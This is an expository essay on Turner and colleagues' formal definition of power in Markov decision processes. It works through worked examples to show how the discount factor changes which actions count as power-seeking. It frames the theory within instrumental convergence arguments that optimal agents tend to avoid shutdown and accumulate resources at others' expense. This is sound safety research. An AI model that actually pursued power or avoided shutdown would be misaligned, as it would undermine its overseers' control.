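# How the discount factor shapes formal power and goal-reaching values

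## Discount factors, values and the formal definition of power

Reinforcement learning studies agents that act step by step and collect numerical rewards. Most work in the field gives the agent a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. A reward ten steps ahead therefore loses 99.9 per cent of its weight when γ = 0.5, but less than 10 per cent when γ = 0.99.

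The discount factor also matters to a dispute about the risks of artificial intelligence. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, help with almost any final goal, so capable agents would tend to pursue them. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied that machines never evolved and so have no instinct to dominate. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) put the dispute into mathematical form by defining how much power an agent has in a given situation and then examining which actions the best policies tend to take. The discount factor appears in nearly every definition in the paper, and some of the theorems hold only at one end of its range.

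### A world with eight states

The setting is a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues' running example is deterministic, so each action leads to one known state. The version below uses simpler names than theirs.

| State | Where the agent can go next |
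|---|---|
| S (start) | L0, X or R0 |
| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| X | X |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |

X is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Such states often represent shutdown. The left and right sides are identical except that the agent can stay at R2 but must move from L2 to L1.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects R(s) at each step it spends in state s. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects by following it from there. The optimal value V∗(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves from s.

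Suppose X gives a reward of 0.6 per step, R1 and R2 give 1, and every other state gives 0. An agent at S can go to X and receive 0.6 per step from the next step onwards, or go right through R0, where it receives no reward, and then receive 1 per step forever. Going to X has value 0.6γ/(1−γ) and going right has value γ²/(1−γ), so going right is better exactly when γ exceeds 0.6. The two values are 0.6 and 0.5 at γ = 0.5, and 5.4 and 8.1 at γ = 0.9. Changing the discount factor alone can therefore change the best first move.

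### Two readings of γ

This example uses γ as a weight. Economists call this time preference, with (1−γ)/γ corresponding to an interest rate. γ can also be read as a probability of continuing. In this reading, the agent does not discount, but after every step the process stops with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The agent receives a reward t steps ahead only if the process continues through t steps, which has probability γ^t. The expected undiscounted total therefore equals the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give both readings and the identity that links them in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*.

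They caution that because γ is the same in every state and for every action, it may be a poor model of an ending that depends on where the agent is or what it does. The power-seeking theory contains both kinds of ending. An agent at S can avoid X by going left or right, but it cannot change the ending built into γ, so an agent that expects to last ten steps does not gain an eleventh by staying out of X.

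If 1−γ is read as the chance of stopping at each step, the agent expects to last 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. This number is commonly called the effective horizon, as in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It is roughly proportional to the time a reward takes to lose half its weight, which is between six and seven steps at γ = 0.9 and about 69 at 0.99. Its length in real time depends on the length of a step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that acts every tenth of a second, whose horizon at γ = 0.95 is two seconds. At γ = 0.9, rewards after the first ten steps still carry about 35 per cent of the total weight, so the effective horizon is not a cut-off.

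### Counting visits

A value depends on both what the environment allows and what the reward function rewards. The visit distribution separates the two. For a fixed policy and starting state, it counts the visits to each state, weighting a visit at step t by γ^t. The policy's value is the sum over all states of each state's count times its reward.

From L1 the agent can stay put or alternate between L1 and L2. Staying gives L1 a count of 1/(1−γ) and every other state a count of zero. Alternating gives L1 a count of 1/(1−γ²) and L2 a count of γ/(1−γ²). At γ = 0.9, L1 has a count of 10 under the first policy, while L1 has 5.26 and L2 has 4.74 under the second. The counts sum to 10 under both policies because step t adds γ^t to the total whichever state the agent is in, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The same holds in stochastic environments because the probabilities of being in the various states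 at step t sum to one.

The total weight on rewards grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches one, and raw value generally grows with it. A state that gives a reward of ½ at every step forever has a value of 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999, even though the rewards are the same in each case. Any measure of power must remove this growth to allow comparison across discount factors.

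### From optimal value to formal power

Turner and colleagues build on a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V∗(s) measures how well the agent can do from state s under one reward function, and its average over a probability distribution of reward functions measures how well the agent can do across many. A convenient distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average reward of one state is then ½, and the average of the larger of two states' rewards is ⅔.

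From X, the agent collects the same randomly drawn reward at every step, so its average optimal value is ½ · 1/(1−γ). From R1, it collects R1's reward once and can then stay at whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so its average optimal value is ½ + ⅔ · γ/(1−γ). The average optimal value from L1 is between these two. If L2's reward is higher than L1's, the agent can collect it only every other step because it cannot stay at L2.

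Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the starting state, over which the agent has no control, and it diverges as γ approaches one. The definition of formal power, which Turner and colleagues write as POWER, corrects both:

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting at s, which reduces the total visit count from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ) − 1 = γ/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes the remaining counts sum to 1. For each reward function, the quantity inside the average is therefore a weighted mean of the rewards the agent later collects under its best policy, so it cannot exceed the highest reward in the environment. Equivalently, formal power is the average, over reward functions, of the best normalised value (value times 1−γ) that the agent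 can obtain from the next step on. At γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the formula is undefined, formal power is defined as the limit.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 50.0 | 1/2 |
| L1 | 5.8 | 58.3 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) |
| R1 | 6.5 | 66.5 | 2/3 |

An action counts as seeking more power than another when the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much formal power as the state the other leads to.

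The definition assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you picking the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Formal power measures what is possible in the environment, which may be far more than an agent with limited knowledge can achieve.

### How often an action is optimal

Formal power does not directly describe what an agent will do, so Turner and colleagues also define optimality probability. An action's optimality probability is the probability that some optimal policy takes it, given a reward function drawn from the distribution. Tied actions all count as optimal, so the probabilities of the available actions can add up to more than one. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to zero, an optimal agent at S moves to whichever of L0, X and R0 has the highest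 reward, so each of the three moves has an optimality probability of one third.

An action can lead to more power without being optimal more often, because formal power depends on how much the agent gains on average and optimality probability depends on how often an action is best. Suppose there are three equally likely reward functions, and action A beats action B by 0.1 under two of them but loses by 1 under the third. A is optimal two times in three, but B has the higher average. Turner and colleagues liken optimality probability to a median and formal power to a mean.

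They also give a small environment in which the action leading to the state with more formal power is less likely to be optimal. From the starting state, going north leads to a state with a formal power of 3/4 in the limit as γ approaches one, and going north-east leads to a state with 2/3. Yet north is optimal with probability 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3. The northern state gives access to every long-run outcome worth having from the north-eastern state, and to others, but for most reward functions going north is a detour. The claim that "optimal policies tend to seek power" therefore does not follow from the definitions and must be proved under stated conditions.

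### What "most reward functions" means

Both measures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that is 1 at the dead end X and 0 elsewhere, X has the highest possible formal power. Uniformly distributed rewards give the expected ranking, but it is fair to question why they should be used.

Turner and colleagues answer with a comparison that works for any distribution. Shuffling a reward function assigns the same numbers to different states, and the set of all versions that shuffling can produce is the function's orbit. If the function assigns eight different numbers to eight states, its orbit has 40,320 members. R1 has more formal power than L1 "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, R1 has more power under at least as many members as L1 does. Ties count for neither. The definition extends to distributions of reward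 functions by shuffling the whole distribution.

At least as many reward functions favour R1 as favour L1. If a reward function favours L1, we can exchange the rewards of L1 and R1, and those of L2 and R2. An agent at R1 can then collect everything an agent at L1 could collect before, because the right side allows every move the left side allows. For the same reason, an agent at L1 can now collect at most what an agent at R1 could collect before. The new reward function therefore favours R1. Repeating the exchange restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions that favour L1 always produce two different ones that favour R1.

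R1 and L1 can tie, though. The eight reward functions that give a reward of 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere form an orbit. Two of them favor R1 (those with the reward at R1 or R2), two favor L1 (those with the reward at L1 or L2), and the other four favor neither, since the rewarded state can't be reached from R1 or L1. In other orbits, more reward functions favor R1 than L1. When rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, shuffling them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and "for most" becomes an ordinary inequality, as in the table of powers.

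The vote weights every shuffled version equally, though Turner and colleagues concede that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others. AI designers usually try to write down a good reward function rather than draw one at random from an orbit. A result "for most reward functions" describes how many reward functions have a property, and using it as a forecast requires a further assumption about how reward functions come about.

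### Goals as a special kind of reward

Many agents aim to reach a particular state rather than accumulate reward. For them, the natural quantity is the goal-reaching value, which is the largest expected value of γ^T that any policy achieves. Here T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, and γ^T counts as zero if it never does. The state R2 is two steps from S, so its goal-reaching value from S is γ², or 0.81 at γ = 0.9. If γ is interpreted as the probability that the process continues at each step, the goal-reaching value is the highest probability of reaching the goal before the process stops.

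A goal corresponds to a reward function that gives 1 on first arrival and 0 afterwards. Giving 1 at every step spent in the goal state is similar but not always equivalent. If the goal is R2, the agent can stay there, so the optimal value from S is γ²/(1−γ), and multiplying by 1−γ recovers the first-arrival value γ². L2 is just as near as R2, but if it is the goal, the agent has to keep leaving and returning, so the same calculation gives γ²/(1+γ), which is 0.43 at γ = 0.9. Sending the agent from the goal into a terminal state with zero reward ensures that it receives the reward only once. A goal-reaching value is therefore specific to one reward function, whereas formal power averages over a distribution of them.

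### From "farsighted" agents to a range of discount factors

The theory covered long horizons from the start. In drafts from 2019 and 2020, Turner and his co-authors wrote about "farsighted" agents, those with γ close to 1. The 2021 NeurIPS version treats γ as a variable from 0 to 1. Some of its theorems hold for every γ but require one part of the environment to contain a copy of another, as the right side of the graph contains a copy of the left. Others apply to a much wider class of environments, but their proofs cover only γ = 1. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), restates the theory and adds a chapter extending it to decision procedures that are not optimal.

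In the graph, the formal power of X and of R1 is the same at every discount factor γ. L1's power equals R1's, at ⅔, when γ is close to zero, but falls to 7/12 as γ approaches one. The graph and the distribution of rewards stay fixed, but the agent's optimal value depends mostly on the states it can enter next when γ is close to zero, and on the recurrent state distributions (the long-run shares of time in each state) it can still reach when γ is close to one.

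## What formal power counts at low and high discount factors

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early draft of the theory, compares two states, W and Q. Which has more formal power depends on the discount factor γ. From W, the agent must move to a corridor state C, where it can enter any of three terminal states. From Q, it can enter either of two terminal states immediately. The agent can therefore reach more terminal states from W, but it can reach one sooner from Q.

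The change in order is easiest to understand at the two ends of the discount factor's range. Unless stated otherwise, rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n+1), which is 1/2 for one reward, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

### At γ = 0: the next states

Formal power counts rewards from the next state onward. If that state is s′, its normalised value is (1−γ) times the sum of R(s′) and the discounted later rewards. Every later reward is multiplied by γ at least once, so only R(s′) remains as γ falls to zero. Turner proves in his dissertation that, when actions have deterministic outcomes, power at γ = 0 is the expected highest reward among the states the agent can enter next.

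W has one next state, so its power at γ = 0 is 1/2. Q has two next states and a power of 2/3. C has three next states and a power of 3/4, as does S, the start of the eight-state world. Two of the states next to S lead to further choices and the third, X, is a dead end, but this doesn't affect S's power at γ = 0.

Turner shows that if rewards are independent and identically distributed, and actions are deterministic at a state and at its neighbours, the action that seeks the most power at γ = 0 leads to the neighbour with the most next states. A room that leads only to three dead ends therefore ranks above a room with two doors into the rest of the building.

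The count is less exact when an action's outcome is random. Suppose one action always leads to state A and another leads to B or B′ with equal probability. The agent can enter three states, but it can only choose between A's reward and the average of the other two. Its power is 31/48, or about 0.65, which is between the 1/2 it would have with A alone and the 3/4 it would have if it could choose any of the three, as Turner's general bounds require.

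### At γ = 1: the long-run outcomes

As γ approaches one, the weights spread over more and more steps, and the share on any fixed number of early steps shrinks to zero. Only how the agent divides its time among states in the long run still matters. For a given policy and starting state, this division is the limit of 1−γ times the visit distribution as γ approaches one, and it is called a recurrent state distribution. In a finite deterministic environment, every policy eventually enters a cycle, and each state in a cycle of k states gets a share of 1/k, with a terminal state counting as a cycle of one state.

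The eight-state world has few enough of these to list.

| Starting state | Recurrent state distributions within reach |
|---|---|
| X | all time in X |
| L0, L1 or L2 | all in L1; half in L1 and half in L2 |
| R0, R1 or R2 | all in R1; all in R2; half in R1 and half in R2 |
| S | all six of the above |

Of the six, the even split between R1 and R2 never matters. It earns the average of their rewards, which cannot beat the larger of the two, and the agent can stay at the state with the larger reward. Turner and colleagues call such a distribution dominated. The even split between L1 and L2 matters because the agent cannot stay at L2, so the split is the best it can do when L2 has the higher reward.

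Power at γ = 1 is the highest long-run average reward the agent can get from a state, averaged over reward functions. It is 1/2 for X and 2/3 for the states on the right. On the left, the agent gets L1's reward plus half of any amount by which L2's reward exceeds it. That excess averages 1/6, counting it as zero when L2's reward is lower, so power is 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12. For S, power is about 0.81, up from 0.75 at γ = 0.

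L1 and R1 each have two distributions that matter, but R1 has more power at γ = 1 because the outcomes on the left overlap. The agent spends at least half its time in L1 whatever it does. The common summary that power near γ = 1 depends on how many outcomes the agent can still reach is therefore safe only when those outcomes are separate.

The agent can end in any of three separate terminal states from W and either of two from Q, so power at γ = 1 is 3/4 for W and 2/3 for Q. The corridor no longer affects power, and W has exactly as much power as C.

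The 2021 version of the theory extends this comparison to other reward distributions. Suppose that swapping states in pairs turns every undominated distribution on one state's list into a distribution on another state's list. Turner and colleagues prove that the second state then has at least as much power at γ = 1 for most reward functions, in the orbit sense of "most". If the second state also has an undominated distribution left over, the reverse statement fails, and the second state has strictly more power whenever rewards are independent, identically distributed, continuous and bounded. Q and W meet both conditions, because swapping Q's two terminal states with two of W's leaves W's third terminal state over.

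The proof uses the same exchange that showed R1 to be at least as powerful as L1. At γ = 1, only the cycles have to match. The version that holds at every γ does not apply to W and Q because it compares whole visit distributions, including the steps leading to the cycle.

Stepping from W to C raises an agent's power from 1/2 to 3/4 at γ = 0, but does not raise it at γ = 1, because every outcome reachable from C was already reachable from W. Turner proves more generally that no action can raise the agent's expected power at γ = 1, so wherever the agent can stay put, staying seeks at least as much power as any other action.

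### From one to nearly one

A discounting agent always has γ below one, so a result at exactly one is useful only if it has implications for values just below one. Turner and colleagues connect the two by proving that power is Lipschitz continuous in γ. For a given environment and a bounded reward distribution, changing γ by d changes power by at most a constant times d.

For a fixed policy, each state's share of the normalised visit count is a ratio of polynomials in γ that stays finite up to γ = 1, so its slope is bounded. There are finitely many policies, so one bound covers them all. Picking the best policy for each reward function and then averaging over reward functions cannot produce a steeper slope than that bound allows.

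Suppose one state's power exceeds another's by g at γ = 1, and neither state's power has a slope in γ steeper than K. The first state still has more power for every γ within g/(2K) of 1. A strict lead at γ = 1 therefore extends to some range below 1, though that range can be narrow if g is small or power changes quickly with γ.

States with equal power at γ = 1 can have different power at lower discount factors. W and C both have a power of 3/4 at γ = 1, but C has more power than W at every lower γ. L1 and L2, which can reach each other, both have a power of 7/12 at γ = 1 and also differ at every lower γ.

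Turner's dissertation makes the stronger claim that the whole ranking of states by power stops changing once γ exceeds some threshold. The printed proof has a gap because it uses Lipschitz continuity to conclude that two power curves can cross only finitely often, but Lipschitz curves can cross infinitely often as they approach a point. The conclusion still holds for uniform rewards, because power then consists of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of polynomials in γ, and such curves cannot cross infinitely often. For an arbitrary bounded reward distribution, the proof needs a further argument.

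### What waiting costs

Between the two ends, W's power follows a simple rule from the draft. Suppose the agent has no choice for the next ℓ steps and then arrives at a state where it may have one. Its power now is

(1−γ^ℓ) · (mean reward) + γ^ℓ · (power of the state it arrives at).

The forced steps carry normalised weights of 1−γ, (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on, which add up to 1−γ^ℓ. The agent cannot influence those rewards, so on average it gets the mean. The remaining weight, γ^ℓ, goes to whatever it can do after arriving. (The dissertation repeats the rule for rewards with different means and leaves a factor of 1−γ out of the printed sum. The simplified form printed just below it is correct.)

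For W, ℓ is 1, the mean is 1/2 and C's power is 3/4, so W's power is (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4. Q's power is 2/3 at every γ, because the agent picks the better of two terminal states at the first step and stays there.

| γ | Power of W | Power of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

An agent choosing between W and Q seeks more power by going to Q when γ is below 2/3, and by going to W when γ is above 2/3. Whether an action is power-seeking therefore depends on γ. With ten forced steps instead of one, W offers more power than Q only when γ^10 exceeds 2/3, that is, when γ is above about 0.96.

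The flip occurs at γ = 2/3 for any reward distribution that is symmetric about its mean, not just the uniform one, but lopsided distributions move it. If each state independently has a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the two states have equal power at γ = 1/(2−p). This is close to 1/2 when rewarding states are rare, because a third option is then worth nearly as much as the second, and even a fairly impatient agent finds it worth waiting for. When nearly every state is rewarding, a third option adds almost nothing, and the flip approaches γ = 1.

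Turner gives another reversal, in an environment where the agent can go up, go down or stay. Near γ = 0, going down leads to the most power. Near γ = 1, going up leads to more power than going down, and staying leads to at least as much as either. He suggests that short-sighted optimal policies might tend to accumulate short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. The power curves alone cannot establish this conjecture about behaviour, because leading to more power does not guarantee that an action is optimal more often.

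### Power can fall as γ rises

As γ rises and the agent cares more about the future, its power increases at state W, stays level at Q, and falls at some other states.

The simplest case in the dissertation is a state, M, with two next states that both lead to the same terminal state. The agent gets the better of two rewards at the first step and has no choice afterwards, so M's power is (1−γ)·2/3 + γ/2 = 2/3 − γ/6. At W, by contrast, the agent has no choice at the first step but has one later.

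L1 is a less obvious case, because the agent there never runs out of choices. Half of all reward functions give L1 a reward at least as high as L2's. The agent then stays at L1 and gets the higher reward, which averages 2/3, at every step. For the other half, its best policy alternates, with the higher reward at odd steps and the lower one at even steps. The normalised weights on the two are 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ), and the lower of two uniform rewards averages 1/3, so this half contributes an average of (2/3 + γ/3)/(1+γ). Taking the mean of the two halves gives the formula already listed for L1's power,

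(2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

Formal power drops from 2/3 to 7/12 with increasing γ, and two thirds of that drop occurs by γ = 0.5. At γ = 0, the agent only needs to enter the better state once. As γ rises, the agent's inability to stay there matters more.

The draft gives a formula for the power of some states. It applies when, for every t, any two states the agent could occupy after t steps either lead to the same next states or are both terminal. No choice then restricts a later one, so the agent can take the best reward available at each step. If n(t) is the number of states it could occupy after t steps, its power is the average of n(t)/(n(t)+1) over all future steps, with weight (1−γ)γ^(t−1) on step t. The values of n(t) are 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on for W, and 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on for M. Raising γ moves weight from the early terms to the later ones, which increases W's power and decreases M's.

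Power can also rise and then fall as γ increases. In one of the draft's examples, the number of options at each step is 2, 3, 1, 1 and so on, which gives a power of 2/3 + γ/12 − γ²/4. Power rises until γ = 1/6, where the three options at the second step are most useful, and then falls to 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

When choices restrict one another, the same formula gives only an upper limit, and power can dip at intermediate discount factors. Suppose a state K has two next states, each leading to a different terminal state. At γ = 0 the agent picks the better of the two next states, and at γ = 1 it picks the better of the two terminal states, so K's power is 2/3 at both ends. In between, both rewards matter, but the choice of next state also determines the terminal state, so the agent can't always get the better of each. At γ = 1/2, K's power is 37/60, or about 0.617.

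### Why power never falls where the agent can always stay

L1's power falls because the agent cannot stay at L2. If every state has a "stay" action that keeps the agent there for certain, formal power provably never falls as γ rises, whatever the reward distribution.

Fix a reward function and write v(s) for the normalised optimal value of state s, that is, (1−γ)V∗(s). Write n(s) for the expected normalised value of the next state when the agent acts optimally at s. The two are related by

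v(s) = (1−γ)R(s) + γ·n(s).

An agent that stays at s forever collects R(s) at every step, so its normalised value is R(s). The optimal value cannot be lower, so v(s) ≥ R(s). Since v(s) is a weighted average of R(s) and n(s), it follows that n(s) ≥ R(s) too.

Now let γ rise slightly while the optimal policy stays the same. Differentiating the equation gives

v′(s) = n(s) − R(s) + γ · (expected v′ at the next state).

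If we substitute the same expression for v′ at each later state, the right-hand side becomes a sum over all future steps. Step t contributes γ^t times the expected value of n − R at the state the agent occupies then. No term is negative, so neither is v′(s).

The optimal policy may change as γ rises. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that, for a fixed reward function in a finite environment, the range from 0 up to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, within each of which the set of optimal policies is constant and the value function is infinitely differentiable. The derivative of v is non-negative inside every interval, and v is continuous where the intervals meet, so v never falls as γ rises. Formal power takes the best action's expected v at the next step and averages it over reward functions. Since both operations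 preserve this property, formal power never falls either.

Two small cases show how the stay action affects normalised value as γ increases. An agent at a state worth 0.3, next to a state worth 1 where it can stay, has a normalised value of 0.3 + 0.7γ, which rises with γ. An agent at L2, when L2 is worth 1 and L1 is worth 0, has a normalised value of 1/(1+γ), which falls from 1 towards 1/2 because the agent has to keep leaving L2 and coming back.

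The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because W's power rises even though neither W nor C has a stay action. A "do nothing" action does not count as a stay action if the state includes a clock or a draining battery, since the state then changes whatever the agent does.

Power-seeking depends on how states' power compares at the same γ, so a rise in power does not necessarily mean more power-seeking. If every state's power rises, their ranking can stay the same.

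### The contrast with empowerment

Salge and colleagues defined an older alternative to formal power, n-step empowerment, as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the state n steps later. This is roughly how much the agent can determine about where it will be then. In a deterministic environment where the agent observes the state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can occupy after exactly n steps, so it is one bit for two reachable states and two bits for four.

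One-step empowerment and formal power at γ = 0 rank states the same way when actions are deterministic and rewards are independent and identically distributed, because both increase with the number of possible next states. The two measures differ over longer horizons. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon n and ignores the agent's discount factor. Formal power covers all future steps, weighted by the agent's γ.

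Letting n grow does not remove the need to choose n, because empowerment may not converge. Suppose a hub H has two neighbours, each of which leads only back to H. An agent starting at H can be in either neighbour after an odd number of steps but must be at H after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between one bit and zero. Its formal power does converge as γ approaches 1. The agent gets the better neighbour's reward at odd steps and H's reward at even steps, so its formal power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which tends to 7/12.

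L1 has exactly this power. L1 and R1 both have an empowerment of one bit for every n, but R1 has more power at every γ above zero. The number of states the agent can reach at each moment doesn't determine whether it can stay in the one it prefers.

A discounted sum of empowerment over different n also fails to show whether early choices restrict later ones, which is the other fault that Turner and colleagues find with empowerment. At K, the first move commits the agent to a particular terminal state. Another state could have the same two next states but let the agent go from either of them to either terminal state. In both cases the agent can be in one of two states at every step, so empowerment is one bit for every n and the discounted sums are equal. Formal power does distinguish the two, since at γ = 1/2 it is 37/60 for K and 2/3 for the state with the free choice.

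Turner and colleagues accept that a different version of empowerment might handle such cases, such as one that measures information about the whole path rather than one moment on it. That version would distinguish K from the freer state because K allows two paths and the freer state allows four. Every version of empowerment also has the advantage of needing no distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues prefer formal power for Markov decision processes because it starts from optimal value.

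Turner conjectures that empowerment sets a minimum for formal power in deterministic environments with a terminal state. An agent with t-step empowerment b can reach 2^b states after t steps, so it can at least aim for the best of them at step t and accept the mean reward at every other step. M meets this minimum exactly, with t = 1. But the reward at step t has a weight of only (1−γ)γ^(t−1). As γ approaches one, this weight approaches zero and the minimum approaches the mean reward, however many states the agent can reach at step t.

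## Which differences in power survive as the discount factor approaches one

In the eight-state world, L1 has more formal power than L2 at every discount factor γ below one, but the two are equal at γ = 1. R1 and L1 have equal power at γ = 0, and R1 has more at every higher γ. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, L1's power exceeds L2's by (1−γ)/(6(1+γ)), and R1's exceeds L1's by γ/(6(1+γ)).

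| γ | L1's lead over L2 | R1's lead over L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.079 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.083 |

An agent can move back and forth between L1 and L2, but it can never cross between the left and right sides. As the discount factor approaches one, differences in power that the agent could remove by moving elsewhere disappear, while those that come from permanently losing a long-run outcome remain.

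### Moves the agent can take back

Turner and colleagues prove an upper bound on the first kind of difference. If all rewards lie between b and c, and two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, then the states' powers differ by at most (c−b)(1−γ).

The proof has the agent at the weaker state, s′, walk to the stronger one, s. It collects at least b on arrival, and from then on it can do whatever an agent starting at s could do, one step late. So

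power of s′ ≥ (1−γ)·b + γ · (power of s).

Rearranging shows that s leads by at most (1−γ) times the amount by which its power exceeds b. No state's power exceeds c, so the lead is at most (1−γ)(c − b), which goes to zero as γ approaches one.

When rewards are independent and identically distributed, the agent earns the mean reward on average during the extra step, so the mean can replace b in the inequality. The difference in power between L1 and L2 equals this tighter limit, because an agent at L2 can only step to L1. If moving between the two states takes k steps instead of one, 1−γ^k replaces 1−γ. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the limit for two states ten steps apart is almost 1/2 at γ = 0.5, which rules out very little. At γ = 0.99 it is below 0.05, and at γ = 0.999 it is about 0.005.

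The same reasoning covers whole environments if they are communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other with positive probability. Turner's dissertation proves that all states in such an environment have equal power at γ = 1, whatever the bounded distribution of rewards. A positive probability is enough because the environment is finite and has no traps. An agent that fails to reach a state can keep trying, and some policy eventually reaches it with probability one. The steps taken to get there carry no weight in the limit, however many there are.

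An agent can still prefer one state to another when the difference in their power vanishes as γ approaches one. Formal power divides out the total weight on future rewards, which grows as 1/(1−γ), so it can hide a difference that the agent still acts on. For independent and identically distributed rewards, the gap in power between two states is (1−γ)/γ times the gap in their average optimal value. L1's lead over L2 in average optimal value rises from 0 towards 1/12 as γ approaches one, while its lead in power falls to zero. R1's lead over L1 in average optimal value is 0.7 at γ = 0.9 and 8.2 at γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit.

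*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which studies AI agents that confuse a person's instrumental goals with their terminal ones, uses a quantity called relative value that captures the differences remaining between mutually reachable states. A state's relative value is the expected sum of rewards, each minus the best long-run average reward, in the limit as γ approaches one. Two states with the same power at γ = 1 can have different relative values because one may be a better starting point for reaching the best long-run outcome.

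### Losses that last

Turner proves that if an agent can reach state s′ from state s with probability one, then s′ has at most as much power as s at γ = 1. This is because the agent at s can go to s′ whenever its reward function favors doing so, and at γ = 1 the steps it takes to get there don't reduce the value it can attain.

On its way to s′, the agent may pass through a state where it needs to take one action, and after reaching s′ it may return to that state and need to take another. A policy in this theory assigns a single action to each state, so it cannot do both. Turner's proof therefore first lets the agent remember whether it has visited s′. By a standard theorem, memory never improves the best discounted value in a finite Markov decision process, and continuity in γ extends this to γ = 1.

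In deterministic environments with independent, identically distributed and continuous rewards, moving from s to s′ strictly reduces power exactly when s can reach some undominated recurrent state distribution that s′ cannot. This need not hold for other reward distributions. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only at the dead end X, an agent that enters X loses no power, even though it can no longer reach any other outcome.

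In the eight-state world, all three moves from S give up long-run outcomes. Power at γ = 1 falls from about 0.81 to 0.67 if the agent goes right, to 0.58 if it goes left, and to 0.50 if it enters X. The move from L0 to L1 is also irreversible, since nothing leads back to L0, but it doesn't reduce power at γ = 1 because every long-run outcome available from L0 is still available from L1.

Turner and colleagues discuss a robot in a room with a vase. If the robot crosses the room, it can cross back, so a long enough horizon makes the two positions nearly equal in power. If it breaks the vase and cannot repair it, it can no longer reach any future with an intact vase, however long the horizon. Turner and colleagues expect choices between separate sets of outcomes to be reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

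The rule that power cannot rise has exceptions when transitions are random. Suppose every action at a state G leads with equal probability to X or to a state from which the agent can enter either of two terminal states. At γ = 1, these next states have powers 1/2 and 2/3, so G's power is their average, 7/12. An agent that reaches the second state has more power than it had at G. The theorem allows this because the agent cannot be certain of reaching that state from G.

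No action could have produced that gain on average, though. At any γ, an action can raise expected power by at most (1−γ)(c−b), because the agent's present power already reflects the option of taking the action. At γ = 0.99, this limit is a hundredth of the range of rewards. Losses have no similar limit. Entering X from S lowers power by 0.25 at γ = 0 and by about 0.31 at γ = 1.

### What a longer horizon does to power-seeking

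At γ = 1, no action can increase the agent's power in expectation, so staying put is maximally power-seeking wherever it is possible.

This result is odd if we think of power-seeking as expansion. At γ = 1, a law student who is certain to become a judge if she tries has at least as much power as the judge she would become. If success is uncertain, being appointed may increase her power, but at γ = 1 applying cannot increase it on average.

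The result also bears on a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that when γ is close to one, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. At γ = 1, an agent's power already includes resources it is certain to be able to collect later, so collecting them now cannot raise its power. Collecting them now can still prevent a fall in power if a rival would otherwise take them permanently. At very long horizons, the conjecture therefore needs some threat of lasting loss, or an appeal to what particular reward functions favour, in addition to the usefulness of resources.

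Maximally power-seeking behavior is also not necessarily likely. A robot idling in the middle of a room keeps all its outcomes open, but for most reward functions some other long-run outcome is better than idling there forever. Turner and colleagues prove that average-optimal policies, which consider only long-run average reward, tend not to end up staying in any given state when others are available. Turner compares power to money, which a consumer earns in order to spend. An optimal agent often has to give up power to reach the best outcome under its reward function.

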